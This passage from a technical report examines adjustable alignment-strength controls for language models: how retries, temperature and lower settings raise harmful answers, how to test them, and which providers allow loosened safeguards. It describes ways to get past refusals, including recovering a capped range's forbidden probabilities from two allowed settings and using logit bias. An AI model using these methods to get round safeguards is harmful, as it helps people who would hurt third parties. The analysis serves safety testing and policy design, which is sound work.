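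| Pattern of failures | Requests answered, one try at each setting | Ten tries at each setting |
|---|---|---|
| The same 2% of requests always get an answer | 2% | 2% |
| The same 4% of requests get an answer half the time | 4% | 4% |
| Every request gets an answer 2% of the time | 18% | 87% |
| A different 2% always get an answer at each setting | 20% | 20% |

The average can't distinguish these cases, so a tester has to keep the results for each request.

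Real failures can be strongly correlated. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) ran attacks on coding agents four times under the same conditions. The attacks succeeded in 46.0% of single runs, and at least one of the four runs succeeded in 55.0% of cases. If each run had an independent 46% chance of success, the second figure would be about 91%. Most combinations of task and agent software apparently failed either nearly every time or hardly ever. However, these runs repeated the same test, and changing a setting could expose different failures.

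How much a user gains by trying several settings depends on how the control works. When it mixes two models' outputs, the log-odds of refusing change linearly with λ. If the reference model refuses less than the aligned one, the lowest permitted λ is then the least safe setting for every request, at least in the simple case of one choice between refusing and answering. A user can start with that setting and gains little by trying the other nine.

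With activation steering, risk does not always rise steadily with strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that the strength at which a token's probability peaks varies with the prompt, although they did not study refusals. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, coherent harmful answers from Qwen3.5-27B became more common as the strength rose from a low level, then less common as the text became incoherent. With a control like this, the least safe setting is between the extremes and may differ between requests, so a user seeking harmful answers can benefit from trying several strengths.

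### Asking again at the same setting

A user can benefit from repeated tries even without an adjustable setting. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they compared one reply, generated by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

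| Model | Answered in the single reply | Answered at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but differ by ten points in the second. Judge errors could inflate the second column. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of fully refused requests would look answered. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge rarely makes that mistake, at least with that model's replies.

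Retrying helps a great deal with a minority of borderline harmful requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got different verdicts in different runs. About 13% of model-request pairs produced a full answer in at least one run. For half of those pairs, a user could expect to get a full answer within about two tries.

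Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that a flat average can hide a growing risk, in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They gave 100 harmful requests to the Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They drew 49 replies per request at each of 49 settings of temperature, top-p and top-k, the last two of which limit the choice to the more likely tokens. The average share of replies that were harmful stayed near 20% at most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with the temperature.

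The effect of repeated tries depends on how success is spread over requests. If a model always answers 20 of 100 requests and never answers the rest, 49 tries at each still yield answers to only 20. If it answers each request a fifth of the time, the average is the same, but 49 tries yield answers to practically all of them. Raising the temperature moves a model from the first pattern towards the second. The software divides the logits by the temperature, so a higher temperature pulls the log-odds of refusing towards zero, whether the model tended to refuse or to answer. Requests that the model almost always refused sometimes succeed, and requests that it usually answered fail more often.

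A user who controls both temperature and λ can combine their effects. In the earlier invented example, the log-odds of refusing were +5 at λ = 1 and +3 at λ = 0.75. Doubling the temperature halves both.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.7% answered | 8% |
| λ = 0.75 | 5% | 18% |

With ten tries, the smallest of these figures rises to 6.5% and the largest to 87%. A provider that tested λ only at the default temperature would miss the worst combination of λ and temperature.

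Studies that vary only temperature disagree about how it affects the safety of real models. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that as the temperature rose to 1.2, the share of requests for which every sampled reply was safe fell from 30% to under 20% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Changing top-p and top-k had little effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that harmful compliance on WildJailbreak rose markedly at temperatures above 0.8. But Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, saw little change between temperatures of 0 and 0.8 in three of four models, and in the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, the failure rate fell from about 8% to 3%. Finding the least safe temperature therefore requires testing each model.

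### What exposure adds for each holder

Researchers have already used differences between models' outputs to undo safety training without retraining. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) lists decoding-time attacks among the reasons to protect refusals during generation. Whether an official setting increases risk depends on what the user could already do without it.

| Holder | Could already do | What the setting adds |
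|---|---|---|
| Someone with both sets of weights | Use any setting, as often as they like | Convenience |
| Someone with only the aligned weights | Steer or retrain the model | Easy access to the reference model's behaviour, if the range reaches it |
| API user | Reword, retry and often change the temperature | Versions of the model that the provider did not offer before |
| Deployer | The same, and write the system prompt | The power to choose a version for all its customers |
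| Customer of a deployer | Reword and retry | Exposure to the deployer's choice, or the choice itself if the deployer passes it on |

When the reference and aligned models are both public, their safety should be judged by the worst result across the whole range of settings, whatever default the publisher recommends. Adjustable alignment most changes what API users can do, because a hosted service otherwise gives them no access to the reference model.

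To measure that change fairly, a tester should allow the same number of tries at the default and lowest settings. Suppose a request succeeds 0.1% of the time at the default and 5% of the time at the lowest setting. After 100 tries, the user has a 9.5% chance of success at the default and a 99% chance at the lowest setting. After 10,000 tries, success is nearly certain at either setting. For a very persistent user, the lowest setting mainly saves tries, which still matters because each try costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice. If a request never succeeds at the default, the lowest setting gives the user something they couldn't get by repeating the request.

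Published comparisons often allow one method more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%, but the first could use up to 392 replies per request and the second only one.

### How to test a model with a strength setting

The tested settings should cover the whole permitted range, including both ends, and every temperature that users can select. Even spacing puts too many tests where results barely change and can miss a sharp drop. A better method is to start with a coarse grid and add points wherever neighbouring results differ. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used nine unevenly spaced strengths from 0 to 20, five of them at 2 or below. But it tested only the direction that strengthens refusals. It left the direction that weakens them, which matters more in a safety test, for later work.

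Results should be broken down by type of harm, because an average can hide failures in one category. If a model answers 36% of requests in one of 18 equally sized categories and none in the rest, the average is only 2%. Larsen sorted his requests by keyword and found unstable verdicts for 89% of those about copyright but for none of those about self-harm. However, he had only 15 self-harm requests, so the true rate could still be as high as about 18%. Broadwater tested 18 categories with five requests each. Repeated sampling revealed failures in many more categories than three replies per request had.

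A report should then give three figures side by side:

- the harmful compliance rate at the default setting
- the rate at the worst single setting
- the share of requests that get a harmful answer at any permitted setting, within a stated number of tries.

The third figure is never lower than the second if the number of tries at each setting is the same. A large gap between them means that the least safe setting differs from request to request.

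The number of samples needed depends on which failures matter. Broadwater found that estimates of the average failure rate settled after 20 to 50 samples per request. But 50 samples have only a 5% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* why the average is also a poor guide to what happens after many tries. For any one request, the chance of getting only refusals falls exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged across a whole test set, that chance can fall much more slowly, because a small group of requests has tiny success rates. They could forecast the long-run trend with far less compute by first estimating how single-try success rates are distributed over requests.

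Testing eleven settings on 500 requests, with 50 samples per request at each setting, takes 275,000 replies for one model at one temperature. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model to give harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The weighted average estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The steering requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester with only API access could not use the method as it stands.

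The same work shows that testing one wording of each request is not enough. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguard, and some paraphrases changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They used estimates from 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, with good accuracy. The prediction assumes that future requests resemble the test set, which is doubtful when users deliberately look for weak points.

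### Judging the answers

The judge needs at least three categories for replies: refusals, harmful answers, and text that is neither. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama-2-7B-chat 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak. The success rate was 100% when every reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 50% when a judge model also considered how specific and convincing the answers were. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

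How the verdicts are combined can also change a comparison between models. In Broadwater's tests, Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful answers about four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. Counting other failures to refuse as well raised the ratio to 11 to 1, and adding gibberish lowered it to 2.5 to 1. Incoherent replies should also stay in the total. If 80 of 100 replies are gibberish, 10 are harmful and 10 are refusals, the harmful rate is 10% of all replies, but discarding the gibberish would raise it to 50% of those that remain.

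Judge errors are a particular problem when the setting itself changes the writing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught)·(true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged)·(1 − true rate)

In one example, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The same thing could happen between two settings of one model. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of clear refusals but 20% of rambling text. As a model moves from refusing to rambling, its measured harmful compliance rises from 2% to 20%, even though none of its answers are harmful. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts at several settings, including the extremes.

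They should also check the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier benchmark had labelled as prohibited political activity. Answering would clearly have broken the provider's policy in only one case.

A harmful answer may also be wrong or useless. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and found that jailbreaks got past the refusals but could sharply reduce accuracy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that this loss shrinks as models become more capable, so it is a less dependable protection in stronger models. Measuring accuracy on harmless questions that a model has been trained to refuse would also suit a strength setting, because a low λ may make the model willing to answer again but less able to answer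 well.

None of these results can be relied on after either the aligned or the reference model changes, because the change alters the difference that λ scales. An old safety margin may no longer apply. Peng and colleagues found that even a little further training can take a model out of its safety basin. Between tests, a provider could track the highest estimated chance of a bad output seen so far in real use as a warning signal, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes.

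### What existing studies leave out

No study described so far covers the whole protocol. The table takes one example of each kind.

| Kind of study | Covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing outputs (Liu and colleagues) | Answer quality at eleven settings | Any rate of harmful compliance |
| Guidance (Dong and colleagues) | Refusals of permitted, off-topic and evasive questions | Harmful requests |
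| Interpolating weights (Peng and colleagues) | 80 harmful requests at about 20 settings | Repeated samples; a separate count of incoherent text |
| Activation steering (Li and colleagues) | Seven strengths in both directions, jailbreaks, over-refusal, a verdict for incomprehensible text | Repeated samples; the worst strength for each request |
| Separate safety control (Sun and colleagues) | Eleven settings, several sets of harmful prompts, over-refusal | The worst setting for each request |
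| Randomness of sampling (Chouldechova and colleagues) | 49 settings with 49 replies each | Any change in alignment strength |

The steering studies come closest to measuring this risk. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* scores harm and coherence separately and reports 16 categories of harm, which most of the other studies don't do. Studies most often omit repeated samples and the worst setting for each request, and hardly any study of an adjustable setting checks whether the harmful answers would be useful. Most studies that draw many samples vary only the randomness, without changing the model's alignment.

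One of these gaps would take almost no work to fill. A team that already has replies to the same requests at several settings can count the requests that got a harmful answer at one or more of them, without generating new text.

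## Who should be allowed to change alignment strength, and within what limits?

An ordinary user should be able to make a hosted model stricter than the released version but not more permissive. Vetted organisations should be able to make it more permissive, in one subject at a time and at settings the provider has tested. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic already let customers loosen some safeguards, but with filters and approved access levels rather than a strength setting λ.

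### Filters that customers can adjust

A filter is a separate classifier that checks prompts, replies or both, so turning it off leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Lowering λ weakens those refusals but doesn't change the filter.

Developers who use Google's Gemini models through its API can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreak prompts. Google's *Safety settings* explains that they can block only content with a high probability of being unsafe, also block content with a medium or low probability, or turn the filter off. These filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5, because Google considers the models safe enough without them for most uses.

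Other protections stay on regardless of the developer's settings. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, which covers Gemini 4 Argon, lists protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Developers also can't turn off the filters for child sexual abuse material and for sensitive personal data such as national ID numbers.

According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filters act as a barrier and do not directly influence how the model behaves. The adjustable filters are off by default, so an application that keeps the default relies on the model's trained refusals and the fixed protections. If Google added a λ control to this product, lowering λ would weaken those refusals while the adjustable filters were off. A provider should therefore turn the adjustable filters on whenever λ falls below 1.

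Developers can also misread what a threshold means. The Gemini API blocks content by its probability of being unsafe, not by how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would find the second more severe. A looser threshold can therefore let through severe content that the classifier gave a lower probability of being unsafe. λ has a similar problem because it measures how much of the alignment training applies, not how much harm the model will permit.

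Microsoft gives customers a narrower range. Its *Configure content filters* describes filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, which block medium- and high-severity content by default. Any customer can tighten them to block low-severity content too, or loosen them to block only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or have it label content without blocking it. In June 2026, only customers managed by a Microsoft account team or enrolled in an eligible programme could apply.

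An application can also choose a guardrail, Microsoft's term for a set of filters, for each request. The customer must have already defined that guardrail, or the service returns an error. A business could use this to apply different filters to staff and the public while using the same model. The same design would suit alignment strength, with applications choosing from a short list of named settings instead of setting any number.

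### Vetted access to less restricted models

OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that loosen cybersecurity safeguards for customers whose identity and work they have checked. Security staff need this because defenders and attackers can make the same request. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had often refused requests from many defenders.

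OpenAI loosens safeguards by relaxing the filters around a model and by training a more permissive model. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a request to write a working exploit for a published software flaw. With standard safeguards, the service flagged the conversation or GPT-5.5 declined. With relaxed filters, the same model wrote the exploit but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less, set up an attack on the live website.

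OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the two approaches on advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication or chaining several exploits. Daybreak is the company's suite of security products, with a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for more dangerous work.

| Configuration | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
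| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters removed (Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Red) | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here because the model itself refused nearly everything. The test uses only the requests most likely to trigger refusals, so it understates how much Blue helps with everyday work. It is still the clearest evidence from a commercial model that changing a filter and changing the model have very different effects. A λ control would act on the model, which provides nearly all the resistance to these requests.

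Reduced refusals on the newest models require the higher approval tier, Red. In late November 2026, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol to Blue customers, but on GPT-6.2 Astra only to customers with Red approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Even Red customers need a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, each covering recent Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

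| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

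Every tier forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) contrasted OpenAI's broad programme with Anthropic's decision to give about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. By October, an individual on a paid Claude plan could apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.1. Access to restricted models can therefore widen greatly within six months, and a provider should expect the same pressure to loosen any limit it sets for λ.

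### Rules when safeguards differ between users

OpenAI assesses dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has thresholds named High and Critical. It placed GPT-5.6 Sol above High and below Critical for cybersecurity. Before releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI evaluated that model separately and placed it in the same range, although it did better than Sol on some tasks it had been trained for.

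This is a useful but imperfect precedent for λ. GPT-5.6-Cyber had received extra training in security skills, so it needed a new evaluation whether or not it refused less. Lowering λ involves no new training but can reveal abilities that refusals had hidden. If a model declines a test task at λ = 1 but would complete it at 0.6, a test at 1 underestimates what users can get from it at 0.6. The provider should therefore assess dangerous abilities at the most permissive setting it plans to offer, and at any setting where the model is more capable.

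Developers can also use capability assessments to decide who gets access. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 after safety tests found critical hacking abilities. By late November, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra only in workspaces and organisations with Red approval.

Providers use contract terms to forbid some uses that the technology permits. Anthropic applies its Usage Policy in full to every tier and can remove a customer who serves others without approval. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy prohibits compromising a system with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. Google reminds developers who loosen its filters that its Prohibited Use Policy still applies. Such terms give a provider grounds to act after misuse, but they do not stop a harmful reply from reaching someone who ignores them.

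### A floor at the released model

If the lowest setting is the model as released, users can adjust it only towards greater safety. UpSafe°C has this kind of floor. A provider could offer it to anyone without checking identities, because no setting is more permissive than the model already on sale.

For blended outputs, the floor would be λ = 1, so the only adjustment left would be extrapolation (λ > 1), with all its side effects. A floor makes more sense for a component trained only for safety. Even then, the component's strength needs an upper limit, because UpSafe°C increased over-refusal in most of its six models.

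A limit on the average harmful compliance rate also leaves a small gap, because a stricter setting may answer some harmful requests that the released model refuses. Suppose the released model answers 2% of harmful requests and a stricter setting answers 1%, but the released model refuses half of the requests in that 1%. Someone who tries both settings gets answers to 2.5%. The provider can close most of this gap by fixing the setting for a whole account or product instead of letting it vary with each request.

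The main drawback of a floor is that it doesn't help security researchers or novelists whose requests the released model refuses. They need either a better-trained model or permission to go below the floor.

### A capped range

A cap lets users lower alignment strength (λ), but only to a fixed limit, which might be 0.8. Microsoft's filters already work this way. Any customer can loosen them until they block only high-severity content.

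Even a modest range of allowed strengths can make it much easier to get an answer to a request the model usually refuses. In the earlier made-up example, where the log-odds of refusing are −3 + 8λ, the model answers 0.7% of the time at λ = 1 and 3.2% of the time at λ = 0.8. Over ten independent tries, a user's chance of getting at least one answer rises from 6.5% to 28%. A provider that looked only at single replies might consider both settings safe.

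There is little evidence on where to set the limit. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a narrow range may be harmless for Llama-2, but every other pair of models would need its own test. A range wide enough to help a professional may also be wide enough to help an attacker, since the same limit applies to both.

### Why a cap depends on hidden probabilities

Anyone who can read the model's full token probabilities at two permitted settings can calculate the probabilities at a forbidden one. With blended outputs, each token's logit changes in a straight line as λ changes, and two points determine a line. If a provider allows λ between 0.8 and 1, the user can recover the reference model:

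log p₀ = log p₁ − 5·(log p₁ − log p₀.₈) + constant

Here p₀, p₀.₈ and p₁ are a token's probabilities at λ = 0, 0.8 and 1. The constant is the same for every token, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. In the made-up example, the log-odds of refusing are 5 at λ = 1 and 3.4 at λ = 0.8, a difference of 1.6. Subtracting five times that difference from 5 gives 5 − 8 = −3, which is the reference model's log-odds. The user has recovered it without using a setting below 0.8.

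The user can write a whole reply this way, one token at a time, if the interface lets them continue a partly written reply. The method is exact only when the provider blends logits, and would be approximate with blended weights.

Rounding the probabilities helps only if the range is narrow. Suppose rounding can change each reported log-odds figure by up to 0.01. The error in the recovered value is then at most 0.09 with a range from 0.8 to 1, but it can reach about 2 with a range from 0.99 to 1, because the user has to multiply the difference by 100.

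Returning only the most likely tokens is also an incomplete defence. Even a short list may include the first words of both a refusal and an answer, which are the words that matter most. If the API lets users add a number, called a logit bias, to a chosen token's logit, they can also raise a missing token until it appears on the list and then subtract the bias from the returned value.

A logit bias alone can also weaken refusals. In the example, subtracting 8 from the refusal token's logit at λ = 1 gives log-odds of −3, the same as the reference model. The effect would usually be smaller in a real model, which can refuse in many other words or start refusing later in the reply. But the opening of a reply strongly influences the rest, so a bias on its first words leaves a serious gap in any cap.

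A provider that caps λ should therefore withhold full probabilities and restrict logit bias wherever users can change the setting. Developers would then lose a way to measure how confident a model is, and outside testers would lose the early warning they get from falling log-odds, which makes safety testing harder. The provider could still offer probabilities at a single fixed setting, since one point is not enough to determine the line, and give vetted testers more access.

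### Permission for one subject

Lowering λ for a security researcher also weakens refusals about weapons, fraud and self-harm. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by relaxing only cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI did so with both filters and a separately trained model, so permission for one subject can be built into the model itself.

Separately trained models also have side effects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on an exercise in finding and reporting vulnerabilities, probably because some of its reports were shorter and less detailed. The announcement gives completion rates only for security requests, so it does not show whether the model also became more willing to help with other kinds of harm. This is worth testing because allowing cybersecurity requests weakened general refusals in PALETTE's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

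Tan and colleagues argue that separate adapters also make permissions easier to audit, because each adapter has a documented scope. They expect that combining permissions for closely related subjects may need extra work to resolve conflicts. If a customer misuses a cybersecurity adapter, the provider can remove it without affecting the customer's other permissions, whereas with λ it would have to restrict everything at once.

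The approach costs more to build, and someone has to decide what each subject covers. It also cannot separate good purposes from bad ones within a subject. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the request is for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts browser cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, although GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused. A security tester could use such a tool on a client's computer, but so could a thief on a stranger's, so the provider has to rely on what it knows about the customer.

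### Identity checks and logs

Identity checks make it harder to misuse a permissive setting anonymously or to open a new account after a ban. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. In-house red teams must document their organisation's security programme and name the team's leader.

A verified customer's account is also worth stealing, so both companies have added security rules. Anthropic requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and it will stop accepting long-lived keys for its Defense tier on 15 December 2026. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key.

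Verification can fail, as it did when OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its process and withdrew access from the individual Blue accounts affected. OpenAI does not say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone misused them. Providers should therefore be able to withdraw a permission quickly, and identity checks should not be the only barrier to a dangerous setting.

Logs help a provider find misuse. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can monitor for cyber misuse. Each log entry would need to include the value of λ, the account, the temperature and the model version. Without the value of λ, an investigator could not reproduce a reply or tell whether the setting caused it.

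OpenAI's process for activating reduced refusals would suit λ well. The company first approves the organisation. An administrator then turns access on for particular projects or users, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes for API projects. On recent models, standard safeguards still apply by default and the user has to select the access level for the request, so one user's need for permissive replies doesn't change what colleagues receive.

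These checks burden honest users, who must give up private information and wait for a decision, and Daybreak is not available in every region. There is also little evidence of what the checks achieve. The companies describe their requirements in detail but publish no figures on how much misuse the checks prevent or how many legitimate applicants they turn away.

### Filters that the setting does not affect

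A separate classifier that checks the model's output keeps working when λ changes, because its own weights stay the same. It can catch a harmful answer whether it came from a low setting, a steering vector or a jailbreak. It is the best safeguard against untested settings, provided users cannot turn it off.

A lower setting still lets more harmful answers through, even with a classifier. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful answers. If the model answers 1% of harmful requests at the default setting, answers to 0.1% of those requests get through. If it answers 40% at a low setting, 4% get through, which is 40 times as many. The classifier may also catch a smaller share at unusual settings if the writing there differs from its training data.

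Filters help but are not enough alone. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, filtering prompts with Llama Guard 3 gave less protection against jailbreaks than changing the model did. A filter that checks the finished reply has more information, because a disguised request can still produce an openly harmful answer.

Filters also add delay and block some legitimate work. Microsoft estimates that each point at which a guardrail checks text adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. That is minor for a conversation, but it adds up when an agent makes hundreds of calls. Blocking legitimate work is harder to avoid for vetted customers, because a filter strict enough to offset a low λ in cybersecurity would block the replies they have permission to receive. For them, the filter should still cover every subject outside their permission and the acts forbidden in every tier.

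### Approving only tested settings

A provider could offer a few named settings that have all passed the same tests, instead of a continuous range. Users then could not choose an untested value. They would also have fewer settings to try on the same request, which matters when different settings fail on different requests.

The number of tests grows quickly if users can also change other parameters. Three strengths, two temperatures and four filter levels make 24 combinations. With 500 harmful requests and 50 replies to each, testing them all takes 600,000 replies. The provider can reduce this to 75,000 by offering three named settings, each with a fixed temperature and filter level.

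Test results may no longer hold after a change to the filter or to either model. On its cloud platform, Google does not update the configurable filter for a model version it has already released. This keeps a tested combination of model and filter unchanged, but older versions don't get later improvements to the filter.

Microsoft advises customers to begin with restrictive filters, relax them only after confirming acceptable behaviour, attack each configuration before use, and measure again after every change. This is sensible, but it leaves the testing to the customer. A small business is unlikely to be able to test a λ setting properly and may not have access to the harmful test requests. The provider should therefore run these tests before it offers the setting.

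### Who should decide?

One argument for letting users and professionals decide is that they know things the model can't verify, such as whether a penetration tester's client has authorised an attack. Refusals can also seriously hinder this work. In OpenAI's August announcement, the chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps says GPT-5.6-Cyber finished in under a day work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. This is a customer's endorsement in a product launch, not a controlled comparison, but complaints about refusals are widespread.

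Vetting also raises a concern about fairness, because a researcher's work can depend on a private company's judgement, with little chance to contest it. If OpenAI finds an individual ineligible, its support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees violations. Providers could address much of this concern by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for decisions and allowing appeals.

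The case for user control is strongest where the user bears most of the risk. An adult who wants crude jokes or grim fiction is a good judge of whether to accept them. The case is much weaker for requests that endanger other people, because the user cannot consent for them. This supports letting users adjust tone and offensive language, but not help with weapons or intrusions. λ is a poor user control mainly because it cannot adjust these separately.

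Providers have better information about misuse across many accounts, and they alone can test a hosted model at every setting. They can also withdraw a setting from everyone when a problem appears. But their judgement is not a neutral standard. OpenAI and Anthropic set different limits in April 2026 although, as Axios notes, they were responding to similar risks. A provider earns money from wider access and suffers bad publicity from misuse, while its customers bear much of the burden of needless refusals. These incentives are a reason for outsiders to review the limits it sets, particularly for the most dangerous subjects.

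The third position is that public weights make API limits pointless. This is largely true for tasks that an open model can do as well as the hosted one, because a determined attacker will use the open model and the limit will mostly inconvenience people who prefer the hosted service. The argument fails when the hosted model is much more capable, because removing an open model's refusals doesn't give it abilities it lacks. For example, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

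A provider should compare its model with the best open model on the dangerous tasks themselves, with refusals removed from both. If the provider's model is only slightly more capable, a strict limit is hard to justify. If it is much more capable, the limit still offers some protection, and the provider should repeat the comparison as open models improve.

### What each holder should control

| Holder | Suitable settings | Main conditions |
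|---|---|---|
| Provider's researchers | The full range, including λ below 0 | Isolated systems, logs, no customer traffic |
| Vetted deployer | Tested settings that relax one subject | Verified identity, activation for each request, fixed filters elsewhere |
| Ordinary user | The released model or a stricter version | An upper limit on strictness, no way to undo the floor |
| Holder of open weights | Any setting | No server-side limit applies |

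Researchers at the provider need the full range because they have to find the settings that fail. To do this well, they also need full token probabilities. But trusting these researchers is not enough reason to give an agent with a low λ access to live systems. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards can cause harm through misalignment as well as misuse, and recommends running them in closed environments away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

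Vetted deployers raise a further problem, because the provider has checked the business but not the business's customers. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak access in products for outside customers and directs such cases to a separate partner programme. Anthropic permits two arrangements if the customer applies for each one:

- In a managed service, the deployer's staff use the model and review the finished work before the client receives it.
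- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive security tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the less restricted model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes work with security companies to build the model into their existing tools, which can spread its benefits without giving every customer direct access. Similarly, a deployer permitted to use a lower λ should not be able to let the public adjust it.

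Without special approval, deployers can reasonably choose thresholds for offensive language or sexual content, as Google and Microsoft allow. A deployer knows whether its product serves novelists or schoolchildren, and the provider often doesn't. Deployers should also be able to prevent their users from lowering a stricter setting.

For ordinary users, the floor on alignment strength has to cover every control they can use. If a provider prevents them from lowering λ below 1 but accepts any logit bias, steering vector or untested tone control, they may still be able to weaken the model's alignment through those controls.

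Someone who holds open weights can remove the provider's identity check, log or output filter. If they have a published pair, such as the base and chat versions of Llama-2, they can also set λ anywhere in its range. The developer can limit this only before release, when it can test the pair at the worst setting and use the results to decide whether to publish both models, only the aligned one or neither.

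Withholding the base model makes it harder for others to reproduce the λ adjustment, but they can still remove the refusals with a little training on harmful data. Extrapolating the weights before release, as Perin and colleagues did, gives only uneven protection. A developer should therefore also withhold the aligned weights if it would not accept the model's behaviour without refusals.
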